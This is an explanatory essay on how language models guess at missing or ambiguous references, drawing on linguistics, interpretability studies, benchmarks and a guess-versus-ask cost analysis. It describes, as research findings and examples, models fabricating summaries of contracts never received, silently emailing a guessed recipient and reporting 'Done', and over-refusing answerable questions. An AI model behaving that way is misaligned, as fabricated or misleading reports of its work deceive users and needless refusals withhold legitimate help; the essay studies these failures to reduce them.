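# How language models guess at references they cannot resolve, and how production systems can limit the damage

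## What an unresolvable reference is and what a model can do with it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people give them requests that refer to things such as a file, a colleague or a clause in an agreement. Sometimes the thing is missing, or the words fit more than one thing. Suppose a user types "Summarise the attached contract and email it to Alex," but the upload fails without an error message, so the model receives only the sentence. The user's address book also lists three people called Alex.

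A reference is a piece of text that points to something else, such as "the attached contract", "Alex", a file path, a customer number or a placeholder. The thing it points to, such as a particular document or person, is its referent. A reference is unresolvable when the information the model has received or looked up does not determine the referent. If the assistant searches the user's sent mail and finds that she discussed the attached contract yesterday with Alex Moreno, then "Alex" is no longer unresolvable, because it probably means Alex Moreno.

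The context is all the text, images and tool results available to the model when it answers. Users easily overestimate what it contains, because their screen can show a paperclip icon even when the software hasn't passed the file to the model. The prior is the model's expectations, based on its training and the general setting, before it has evidence about the particular case. A model with no contract in its context still has a prior that contracts name parties and include payment and termination terms. It can write a plausible summary from that prior without using anything from the user's contract.

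### Agents, tools and retrieval

The second half of the request calls for an action. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient's address and the body of the message. Other code then executes the call. That code can check that the address is well formed, but it can't determine which Alex the user meant. Linking the name to one specific record, which is called entity binding, has to happen before the message is sent.

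A schema formally specifies the fields an output or tool call must have and the values they can take. If the schema requires a recipient and accepts only an email address, a model that cannot tell which of the three Alexes is meant has no valid way to leave the field open. Some schemas therefore include an escape value, such as null or "insufficient evidence", that the model can use to report that the answer is missing.

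Retrieval is the usual way to handle documents that are too long or too numerous to show the model in full. Software searches the collection and puts a few passages into the context, typically the ones that best match the question. The model doesn't see the rest, even if it includes a passage that changes the meaning of the ones retrieved.

### Three situations

In the simplest case, nobody supplied the thing the reference points to. The contract is one example. Another is a colleague's note that reads "please fix the figures I circled", clipped to a page with no circles. In software, a mailing program may give the model a letter that still has a placeholder where the customer's name should be.

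The three Alexes are a different problem because several candidates fit. Someone in a kitchen asks for the big pan, and there are two big pans. A coding agent receives an instruction to restart the test server and finds two machines with that label. In these cases there are at least candidates to compare, and the surrounding evidence may favour one, but a wrong choice affects a real person or machine.

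The third situation is harder to notice, because the reference looks clear but the text that defines it is somewhere else. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Someone who has only that clause would probably think the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, but the definition implies otherwise. A lawyer might guess from the capital T that a definition exists, but could not tell from it what the definition contains. Wu and Xiao also give the everyday example of "tank", which in many game communities means a player who takes hits to protect the group. In a software setting, a manager might ask an assistant to count "active customers" when the company's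 data dictionary, which the assistant never opened, restricts the term to people who paid in the last ninety days.

A careful reader can notice that a file is missing or that an address search returned three rows. There is no similar sign that the reader hasn't seen a definition, so an instruction like "ask if anything is unclear" will probably help less in that case.

### Six possible responses

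The first five responses in the table follow the categories of agent responses to missing information in *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The sixth is abstention, declining to answer or act because the needed information is missing.

| Response | The missing contract | The three Alexes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | The model asks the user to upload the file again and writes no summary until it arrives. | The model asks "Chen, Moreno or Novak?" and sends nothing until the user replies. |
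| Proceed and ask | The model offers a blank outline for the summary and asks for the file. | The model drafts the email and asks which Alex should get it. |
| Proceed with a flagged assumption | The model finds a draft contract in the user's folder, summarises that, and states that it assumed this was the one. | The model emails Alex Moreno and tells the user that it assumed she meant him. |
| Proceed with an unflagged assumption | The model summarises a contract it has never seen, as if it had read it. | The model emails Alex Moreno and reports "Done, I've emailed Alex." |
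| Omit the part | The model emails Alex a covering note with no summary and no explanation. | The model returns a summary and never mentions the email. |
| Abstain | The model reports that no contract arrived and that it cannot summarise one. | The model reports that three contacts match and that it has sent nothing. |

Here, a clarifying question is one whose answer would settle what the reference means, such as "Which Alex?" but not "Could you tell me more?"

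The two kinds of assumption can involve the same guess about the same Alex, but the user learns about the guess in only one of them. Knowing about it helps her a lot with a summary, which she can discard, but much less with an email, at least if the model mentions the assumption only after sending.

Some unflagged assumptions are also fabrications, meaning that the model asserts specific content about a referent that was never available to it. An example is inventing the terms of the missing contract. Silently picking Alex Moreno is an unflagged assumption but not a fabrication, because he exists, his address is genuine, and he may well be the right person. A random pick would be right one time in three, and a pick based on the user's recent correspondence should do much better.

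### How people handle the same problem

People often leave references open, and their listeners usually understand them anyway. Clark and Murphy (1982) argued in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* that speakers fit each utterance to particular listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what it means. In one of their examples, Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre may have met many men yesterday, but he knows that Anne knows about only one of them, Jacques, so he concludes that she must mean Jacques. He assumes that she would not have used that phrase unless she expected him to identify the right man.

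His reasoning draws on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions that two people share and take each other to share. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. Clark and Murphy list three sources of common ground. Two people can take for granted whatever all Parisians know if they recognise each other as Parisians, a film if they saw it together, and anything they have already mentioned if they have been talking.

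They also report an experiment in which a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. When he asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students answered that it was Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 assumed that he meant Reagan. The words "this man" fit both men equally well, so the students chose between them by how likely the speaker seemed to think they were to know the answer. Listeners can sometimes resolve a reference in this way even when its words fit several candidates equally well. A colleague who knows that the user works with only one of the three Alexes would not have to ask which one the user meant.

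Listeners also fill in facts that nobody has told them. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) considers a speaker who says, out of the blue, "All Fred's children are asleep." The sentence presupposes, or takes for granted, that Fred has children. A listener who didn't know this normally adds it to what both parties accept, provided nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. He contrasts it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. Von Fintel, in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, describes the context as adjusting "quietly and without fuss".

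The phrase "the attached contract" presupposes that a contract exists and that the user attached it. A listener who accommodates both presuppositions is right only about the first. The listener learns that the contract exists, but can't summarize it without knowing its terms.

The theory also handles some references less well than others. On Lewis's account, a phrase like "the cat" picks out the most salient cat, the one that stands out most at that point in the conversation. He explicitly set aside cases where two candidates tie or none stands out, which are very nearly the two problems in the opening request. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listeners also find it hard to accommodate names and thin descriptions. For example, "Fred is looking for the person" sounds odd if no particular person is under discussion. A likely reason is that accommodation works only for unremarkable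 information that the listener can connect to something already shared, but linguists have not settled the matter, and some fuller descriptions, such as "the lonely carpenter", cause trouble too. Someone who hears "email it to Alex" with no particular Alex in mind will therefore usually ask which Alex is meant.

But people also make silent guesses. Clark and Murphy discuss the sentences "Marie took some picnic supplies out of the car. The beer was warm." The first sentence doesn't mention beer, so readers infer that it was among the supplies. In an experiment Clark and Murphy cite, readers took about a fifth of a second longer when they had to make this inference than when the first sentence mentioned the beer. People often later remember hearing what they had only inferred.

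Such guesses do little harm in conversation because people check that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call this process grounding. The parties try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. If the listener looks puzzled, the speaker tries again. In one recorded conversation, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the partner replies, "Joe Wright you mean?" In another, an expert helping a novice assemble a pump names a spout, waits for an "Okay", and only then explains where it goes. Because misunderstandings are so easy to repair, a rough phrase and a possible question often take the two people less effort than a perfect phrase would have taken the speaker. This seems to explain why users type "email it to Alex".

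Much of this is missing in writing. Email has only two of the eight properties Clark and Brennan use to compare media: the recipient can reread a message, and the sender can revise it before sending. The two people don't share surroundings, see each other's faces or get immediate replies. Chat is quicker than email, but the model still cannot see the user frown. Clark and Brennan also count a relevant next turn as good evidence of understanding, since a person who gives a fitting answer has presumably grasped the question. A model that fluently summarizes a contract it never received therefore gives the user the usual evidence of understanding without having understood the reference.

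Wu and Xiao apply the idea of common ground to the third situation. Whoever drafted the reporting clause wrote it for people who already knew the contract's definitions. A language model shares mostly general usage with that drafter, so a meaning peculiar to the contract may fall outside their common ground. Asking more questions would help in some of these cases, but an assistant that asked about every loose phrase would derail most interactions. *Grounding*, a book chapter on how computer systems establish common ground, describes the task as refining and confirming an uncertain interpretation without that disruption.

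### How this differs from wrong recall and misreading

People often use the word "hallucination" for any confident falsehood from a model, but two kinds of error need to be distinguished here. Suppose a model summarizes a contract in its context and writes that either party may end it on 30 days' notice, when the contract requires 60. Researchers call this a faithfulness error, and anyone can catch it by comparing the summary with the contract. If the user had instead asked what notice period a country's law requires, and the model recalled the wrong figure, that would be a factuality error, which has to be checked against the law itself. Researchers use a third term, knowledge conflict, for cases where the text in the context contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model may follow either.

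In all three cases, the problem is what the model did with information it had or should have learned. Wu and Xiao treat a missing local definition as a separate problem, because the input lacks the needed evidence and the answer can be judged only against the full source document. The same reasoning applies to the contract that failed to upload. For Alex, the standard is what the user meant, which may not be written down anywhere.

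The distinction affects which errors a reviewer can catch. A reviewer who requires every claim to be supported by the context would reject the invented summary, because the context contains no contract. The same reviewer might well accept the wrong answer about Trademarks, because it fits the reporting clause and neither the model nor the reviewer has seen the part of the agreement containing the definition that contradicts it.

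## How a model produces an answer when the referent is missing

Suppose first that the contract does arrive and the user asks how much notice she has to give. The model has to connect "notice" in her question with the clause that sets the notice period. Almost all current language models do this with a design called the transformer. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its activations, and updates these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier token, then copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

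This gets harder when the context holds several similar things. If the user attached a lease with 60 days' notice and a loan agreement with 30, both figures match a query about notice, and the model has to track which figure belongs to which document. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that models use abstract labels, or binding IDs. The activations for "lease" and "60 days" would carry one label, and those for "loan" and "30 days" would carry another. To answer a question about the lease, the model would retrieve the figure with the lease's label. In one test, the researchers swapped the activations of two attributes, which here would put "30 days" where "60 days" had been. The model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so it wasn't simply going by the attribute's position in the text.

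*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later found that models combine three mechanisms. A positional mechanism, which uses the order in which the text introduced each item, works well near the beginning and end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle. The other two give a sharper signal. A lexical mechanism looks for the word bound to the target, such as "lease", and a reflexive mechanism points directly at the target. The paper found this mixture in nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, across ten tasks. When binding fails, the model misreads its context, for example by reporting the loan's notice period as the lease's.

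Suppose the upload failed. An attention head's weights over the available tokens add up to one, so it has no direct equivalent of a database search that returns zero rows. It can put most of its weight on an uninformative token, such as the first one, and copy very little. But the model still has to produce a next token, and if it starts to state a notice period, the figure has to come from the prior.

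### The probability of a guess

The probability that the model gives a particular answer can be split up according to what the missing thing might be:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(r | context) × P(answer | r, context)

The sum runs over the candidate referents r, here all the contracts the user might have meant to attach. The first factor is how probable each candidate is, given the context. The second is how probable the answer would be if that candidate were the right one. The formula helps show where an answer comes from, but it is an identity that any consistent set of probabilities satisfies, not a procedure the model follows step by step. When the contract is in the context, the first factor is close to one for that contract and close to zero for the others, so the answer depends on how well the model reads it. When the contract is missing, nothing distinguishes it from others of its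 kind, so the first factor is just the prior.

In an invented example, the model's prior over contracts like the one the user seems to mean gives a 30-day notice period a probability of 0.60, 60 days 0.25 and 90 days 0.15. If the model would report the figure correctly when given the contract, the second factor is one for the matching figure and zero for the others, so the sum gives "30 days" a probability of 0.60.

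If the developer has set the model to choose the most probable answer, it will reply "30 days" every time, although its probabilities imply a 40% chance that this is wrong. If the model instead samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it will reply "30 days" about 60 times in a hundred. Many systems use a setting called temperature to favor the more probable answers without always choosing the top one. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which raises the share of "30 days" to about 81%. The answers become more consistent, but the model has no more information about the user's contract.

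Repeated agreement therefore measures how concentrated the distribution is, not how much evidence supports it. If 98% of such contracts used 30 days, even the sampled answers would almost always agree, though the model had not seen the contract. Conversely, a model given a badly scanned contract might assign similar probabilities to 60 and 80 days. Its answers would split, though it has far more information about this contract than a model with no scan.

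Evidence changes the first factor. Suppose the user also mentions that she has "about two months to get out of it", and that people write this with probability 0.80 when the period is 60 days, 0.05 when it is 90 and 0.02 when it is 30. Multiplying each probability by the prior for that period and rescaling gives 60 days a probability of about 0.91. The model now answers "60 days" with good reason. But the answer itself looks just like the earlier "30 days", because both are a single confident figure about a document the model has never seen.

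A summary needs more than one such detail. If the model also has a 0.5 probability of guessing the payment terms correctly and a 0.7 probability for the governing law, and the three guesses are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. Once the model has written "30 days", those words are part of its context with nothing to mark them as a guess, and the rest of the summary will tend to fit them.

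Other missing facts have a flatter prior. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday has 365 roughly equally likely candidates, so guesses vary, and asking again exposes them. Some definitions of confabulation include this inconsistency. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, describes it as answering without enough knowledge, so that the answers are arbitrary or inconsistent with each other. A check designed around that description would miss a stable guess at a notice period.

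Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Semantic entropy samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it separates answerable from unanswerable questions in ten small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. Checking whether several different language models agree did better, at 0.54 to 0.76, though models trained on much the same text presumably share many of their priors. The test was somewhat unfavorable to semantic entropy, which is a tool for catching wrong answers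 in general.

### Why a gap is hard to notice

A model that noticed the missing contract could avoid all this by asking for it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tests a basic form of noticing what is missing. Each model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. For poems, the prompt described the copy as a student's recitation and asked which lines the student had missed. The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, drawn from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). The original and the copy together average only about 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could solve every task.

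Fu and colleagues scored the lists with F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, which penalises a model for leaving out missing lines and for listing lines that were not missing. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning came second at 69.6. Both scored above 95 on number sequences, but no model scored above 40.0 on pull requests. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. Some models may have been rewriting the whole document to find the gaps.

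The models were much better at finding inserted lines than missing ones. Fu and colleagues tested three of them by inserting lines from Harry Potter at the same rate as they had deleted lines in the original test. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests. When they had to find omissions instead, their scores fell by 56.9% on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that with many deletions, several missing lines often come in a row, so the model can keep copying until it reaches a line that is still there.

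Their explanation for the main result is that a query can match the keys of an inserted line's tokens, but a deleted line leaves no tokens to match. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, without extended reasoning, rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less.

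This fits the attention account but doesn't prove it. The marker also shows how many lines are missing and where they were, which would help a human proofreader just as much. An experiment that gave the same information another way, such as in a list of line numbers, would better separate the two explanations.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to a missing attachment. AbsenceBench tells the model that something may be missing and supplies the original for comparison. A user whose upload failed does neither, and Fu and colleagues note that more natural settings may well be harder. But the phrase "the attached contract" is a clue, because the context contains the phrase but no contract. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. The gap between finding insertions and finding omissions is more informative. It also suggests a simple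 remedy, which is for software to write "attachment failed to load" into the context so that the model has some text to attend to.

### Familiar names and the decision to decline

Models sometimes decline to answer, so something inside them must separate questions they can answer from those they can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in two small Gemma 2 models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of them active at once, and looked for directions that were active for only one of the two groups.

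Researchers have found directions in language models' activations that distinguish known entities from unknown ones. These directions were mostly in the middle layers, and the same ones worked for all four kinds of entity tested. The known direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown direction on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

These directions affect whether the model answers or declines. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening one direction at a time. The strengthened unknown direction made the model decline almost every question, and could even make it decline to answer about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known direction had a smaller effect, but it did lead the model to give false details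 about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to answer about. The unknown direction works partly by making the heads that fetch facts about an entity attend less to its name. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

This signal responds to names, which is worrying when a reference is missing. A request to summarise "the attached Microsoft licence" contains a very familiar name, although the model has never seen this particular licence. If the name activates the known direction, it will push the model towards answering when it should stop. This is an inference from the experiments, which covered facts about public entities and not missing files. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts. The general pattern has some support, however, because Nguyen and colleagues cite mechanistic studies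 in which misfiring entity recognition led to hallucinations.

Behavioural tests suggest that models differ widely in how they treat names that only look real. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers invented 200 two-part Latin names for bacteria and asked 57 models to classify the species. The prompt allowed "NA" for an unknown species, but 33.6% of the replies gave a classification anyway. The rate for individual models ranged from 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct to 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, so some models can evidently withhold an answer when a name merely sounds plausible.

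Nguyen and colleagues studied questions closer to the case of a missing referent. One of their three datasets pairs questions with passages that don't contain the answer. Another has questions that need several documents, with one document removed, as might happen when retrieval fails. The third contains open questions that nobody can answer definitively.

One study measured the model's leaning just before it produced its first token, when it had a score for every possible token. The measure was the highest score among tokens that would start a substantive answer, minus the highest score among tokens that would start something like "I don't know". A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

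The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of components, about 5% of the total in a typical model. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards declining mostly act after roughly 80% of the layers and are often too weak to turn a positive margin negative.

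The margin doesn't show that the model "knows" it can't answer and ignores this, since the margin is the model's own preference and the model mostly acts on it. Stronger evidence comes from a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained to take those components as separate inputs. It was right 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the margin. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components did much worse, so the original components seem to carry information that is lost when the model adds them up. On two datasets outside its training data, the classifier's advantage shrank to about 7 points, which suggests that part of the original gain came from quirks of the training data.

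Strengthening the components that favour declining to answer is a cruder fix. Moderate strengthening cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20% but raised wrongful refusals from 32% to 42%.

### Why training favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation for why models tend to answer, with one part for each of the two main stages of training.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to test whether a statement is valid, by counting it as valid if its probability is high enough. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice this test's error rate. The test will often fail when no pattern in the data separates true statements from false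 ones, as with birthdays. As a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) contrasts such one-off details with recurring regularities like grammar, which models can learn without this problem. The contents of a private contract are an extreme case, since they typically don't appear in the training text at all. The general form of contracts does recur, and it gives the model the prior behind a plausible summary.

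Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, could teach it to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but its rubric might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

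Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being correct then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Their paper gives 2, which seems to be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The table applies their rule to three guesses from the running example. Declining to answer scores 0 in every column.

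| Guess | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three Alexes, at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.67 | −5.67 |
| "30 days", from the prior alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| "60 days", after the user's remark | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

With no penalty, even the random Alex is worth a try. At t = 0.75, only the guess with real evidence behind it survives.

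Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to settle the question.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers let Gemma 27B choose whether to answer or decline in 1,000 trials. It tended to decline only when its confidence was below 38.6%. If that confidence matches its real chance of being right, the model behaves as though a wrong answer lost only about 0.63 points on this scale. When the researchers gave it explicit thresholds, it adjusted imperfectly, treating each extra percentage point of its own confidence as worth about two thirds of a percentage point of threshold. Writing a threshold into a prompt will therefore change a model's behaviour, but the actual cutoff may differ from the one requested.

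The incentive argument is persuasive but limited, because it is mostly arithmetic about an ideal test-taker. The survey of benchmarks shows how the field scores models in public. It doesn't show what developers reward in training, and those rewards could penalise fabrication even if the leaderboards don't. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, says that training on examples that encourage refusals improved the models' factuality. If the same leaderboards influence every developer, it's also hard to explain why, in the bacteria test, one model invents a classification for almost every fake species and another for almost none. At the least, developers seem to have a lot of room to resist the pressure. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

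Models can also be too reluctant to answer. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, they leaned towards declining on 32% of the questions they could have answered. A model trained only to score well under right-or-wrong grading would never do that. The errors look more like the result of several conflicting pressures, with a poorly placed boundary between answering and declining, than like a consistent policy of guessing.

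Ambiguous references are also a problem for the theory, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because it defines an error using only the prompt and the response. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, neither text shows that the answer is wrong. "Email it to Alex" raises the same problem. The arithmetic in the table still applies to that request, since it needs only the probability that the model chose the right person. But a benchmark could score the choice only if its designers had recorded whom the user meant, and it would also have to give some credit for asking.

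A single threshold also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Kalai and colleagues concede this too, but defend the scheme as a practical compromise for benchmarks. In a deployed system, a penalty of 1 might be about right for a mistake in a draft that the user will read anyway, but even 9 could be far too low for sending a confidential contract to the wrong Alex.

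## When guessing a missing detail works and when asking is better

Most missing details cause no trouble. A user types "open reprot_final.docx", and the folder has only one file with a similar name, report_final.docx. Someone reading a list of three hotels writes "tell me more about the second one". A programmer asks for a function that sorts dates and doesn't name a language, but every file in the project is in Python. Asking for clarification in any of these cases would annoy the user.

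These guesses are safe partly because one candidate is far more probable than any other. The user also sees the result immediately and can tell whether it is right. If it is wrong, she loses a few seconds closing the file or typing "no, the other hotel".

Small changes can make guessing unsafe. "Delete reprot_final.docx" has the same obvious candidate as before, but if the guess is wrong, the user may not be able to recover the file. "The second one" becomes ambiguous if the assistant has just shown two lists. And if a user in Toronto asks for a budget in dollars, she may not notice from the result that the assistant used US dollars, because the figures look plausible in both currencies.

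Sometimes the user has nothing particular in mind. A programmer who asks for a function without naming a language might be happy with either of two, so either guess would be right. This makes many everyday guesses easier than working out which Alex a user means.

### How often the guesses are right

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models guess requirements that a developer has left out of a prompt. For example, a travel assistant's prompt might not mention visas, although travellers would want a reminder about them. The researchers drew up 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took candidates from published prompts, GPT-4o's suggestions and an analysis of model errors, then kept those that at least one of three human annotators thought important. Each test prompt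 stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task and omitted the rest. Scripts and language-model graders checked how often the outputs met each requirement, and the language-model graders agreed with humans 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. That share excludes requirements a model met less reliably, such as in 90% of its outputs, so it is not the overall rate at which the models guessed right. Leaving a requirement unstated reduced the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

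Models reliably guessed 70.7% of unstated formatting requirements, such as putting a summary at the top, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning about the weather where it matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training has built in formatting conventions because they are nearly universal, while conditional requirements cover unusual situations that are hard to predict. Developers weren't very good at telling which requirements they needed to write down, since models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts even when the test prompt left them out.

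Correct guesses also depended on what else was in the prompt. The rate at which outputs met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues controlled for requirements that conflict with each other, the gap widened, to 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones.

They also compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Most updates left a requirement's success rate about the same or improved it. But when the model changed, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A developer who left those requirements out because the May version already met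 them would have had no reason to expect these drops.

Models follow a long list of requirements less well than a short one, so writing everything down is an imperfect remedy for missing details. Models met 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but when a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best subset to state, which improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably handle long lists better.

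Users leave out different details than developers do, especially when they can include a picture. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected questions with images from nine Korean online communities. One person shows a metal fitting on a ceiling and asks, "How do I remove this?" Another shows a scene from a video game and asks whether there are more dragons besides the three in the picture, without naming the game. GPT-5.1 rewrote each of 653 questions to state what the asker had left out, and human annotators checked and corrected the rewrites. Models answered both versions, and a grader marked each answer against a checklist of one to five points. The researchers repeated the test with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange.

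| Model | Korean, original | Korean, rewritten | English, original | English, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

Choi and colleagues removed questions that three older models already answered well, and this step alone discarded 87.6% of the questions it was applied to. The test therefore mostly leaves out casual questions whose missing details a model can easily infer, so the scores for the original questions are not everyday success rates.

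The gain from rewriting is more informative, but it mixes two effects, because the rewrites also describe what the image shows. The one about the dragons names the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who sets the task. A model that didn't recognise the game therefore gets help with recognition as well as with what the asker meant. This may partly explain why GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model in the table, gained so much on the Korean questions. Even with this help, GPT-5 recovered only 9.6 of the 52 points it had lost on the originals, so most of its difficulty had other causes.

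A model can also search for the missing information. With web search, GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original Korean questions, against 57.6% on the rewritten ones without search and 59.7% with both rewriting and search. Search alone produced about four fifths of the gain from rewriting alone. Given this result, Choi and colleagues' conclusion that search can't make up for what users leave out seems too strong. They reason that a question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for.

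### The arithmetic of guessing and asking

Suppose a model can either guess a missing detail or ask a question that is certain to settle it. Let p be the probability that the guess is right. A correct result is worth V to the user, a wrong one does damage L, and answering the question costs her c. On average, the two choices are worth:

Guess: pV − (1 − p)L

Ask: V − c

Guessing is better when pV − (1 − p)L is greater than V − c, which rearranges to:

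(1 − p)(V + L) < c

When the guess is wrong, the user misses out on the V she would have had and also suffers L. The left side is this combined loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. Solving for p gives the confidence the model needs before it should guess:

p > 1 − c/(V + L)

Guessing and asking can be compared by how much of the user's time each saves. Suppose a good draft saves her ten minutes, answering a question takes one, and a bad draft wastes two. The model should then guess only if p, the probability that its guess is right, is above 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The earlier guess of "60 days" for the notice period, at 0.91, is just below that, so asking would be slightly better.

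Sending a confidential contract to the wrong Alex could plausibly do damage equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work, or roughly four weeks full-time. With L at 10,000 minutes, the required confidence rises to 1 − 1/10,010, or about 0.9999.

The formula assumes that the user loses the full V + L after a wrong guess, but she often notices the mistake and fixes it. If that takes three minutes in all, she loses 3 minutes instead of 12. If she notices only some of the time, her expected loss is an average of the two, weighted by how often she notices. The next table applies this to made-up rates of noticing, with V = 10 and c = 1 as before.

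| Case | Average cost of a wrong guess | Guess if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, user never notices the mistake | 12 | 0.92 |
| Draft with an unflagged assumption, user notices 30% of the time | 9.3 | 0.89 |
| Draft with a flagged assumption, user notices 90% of the time | 3.9 | 0.74 |
| Draft with an obvious mistake, user always notices | 3 | 0.67 |
| Confidential email, no repair possible | 10,010 | 0.9999 |

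In a draft, a model can make a guess that would otherwise be too risky if it states its assumption in a single sentence, such as "I assumed you meant the 2025 lease."

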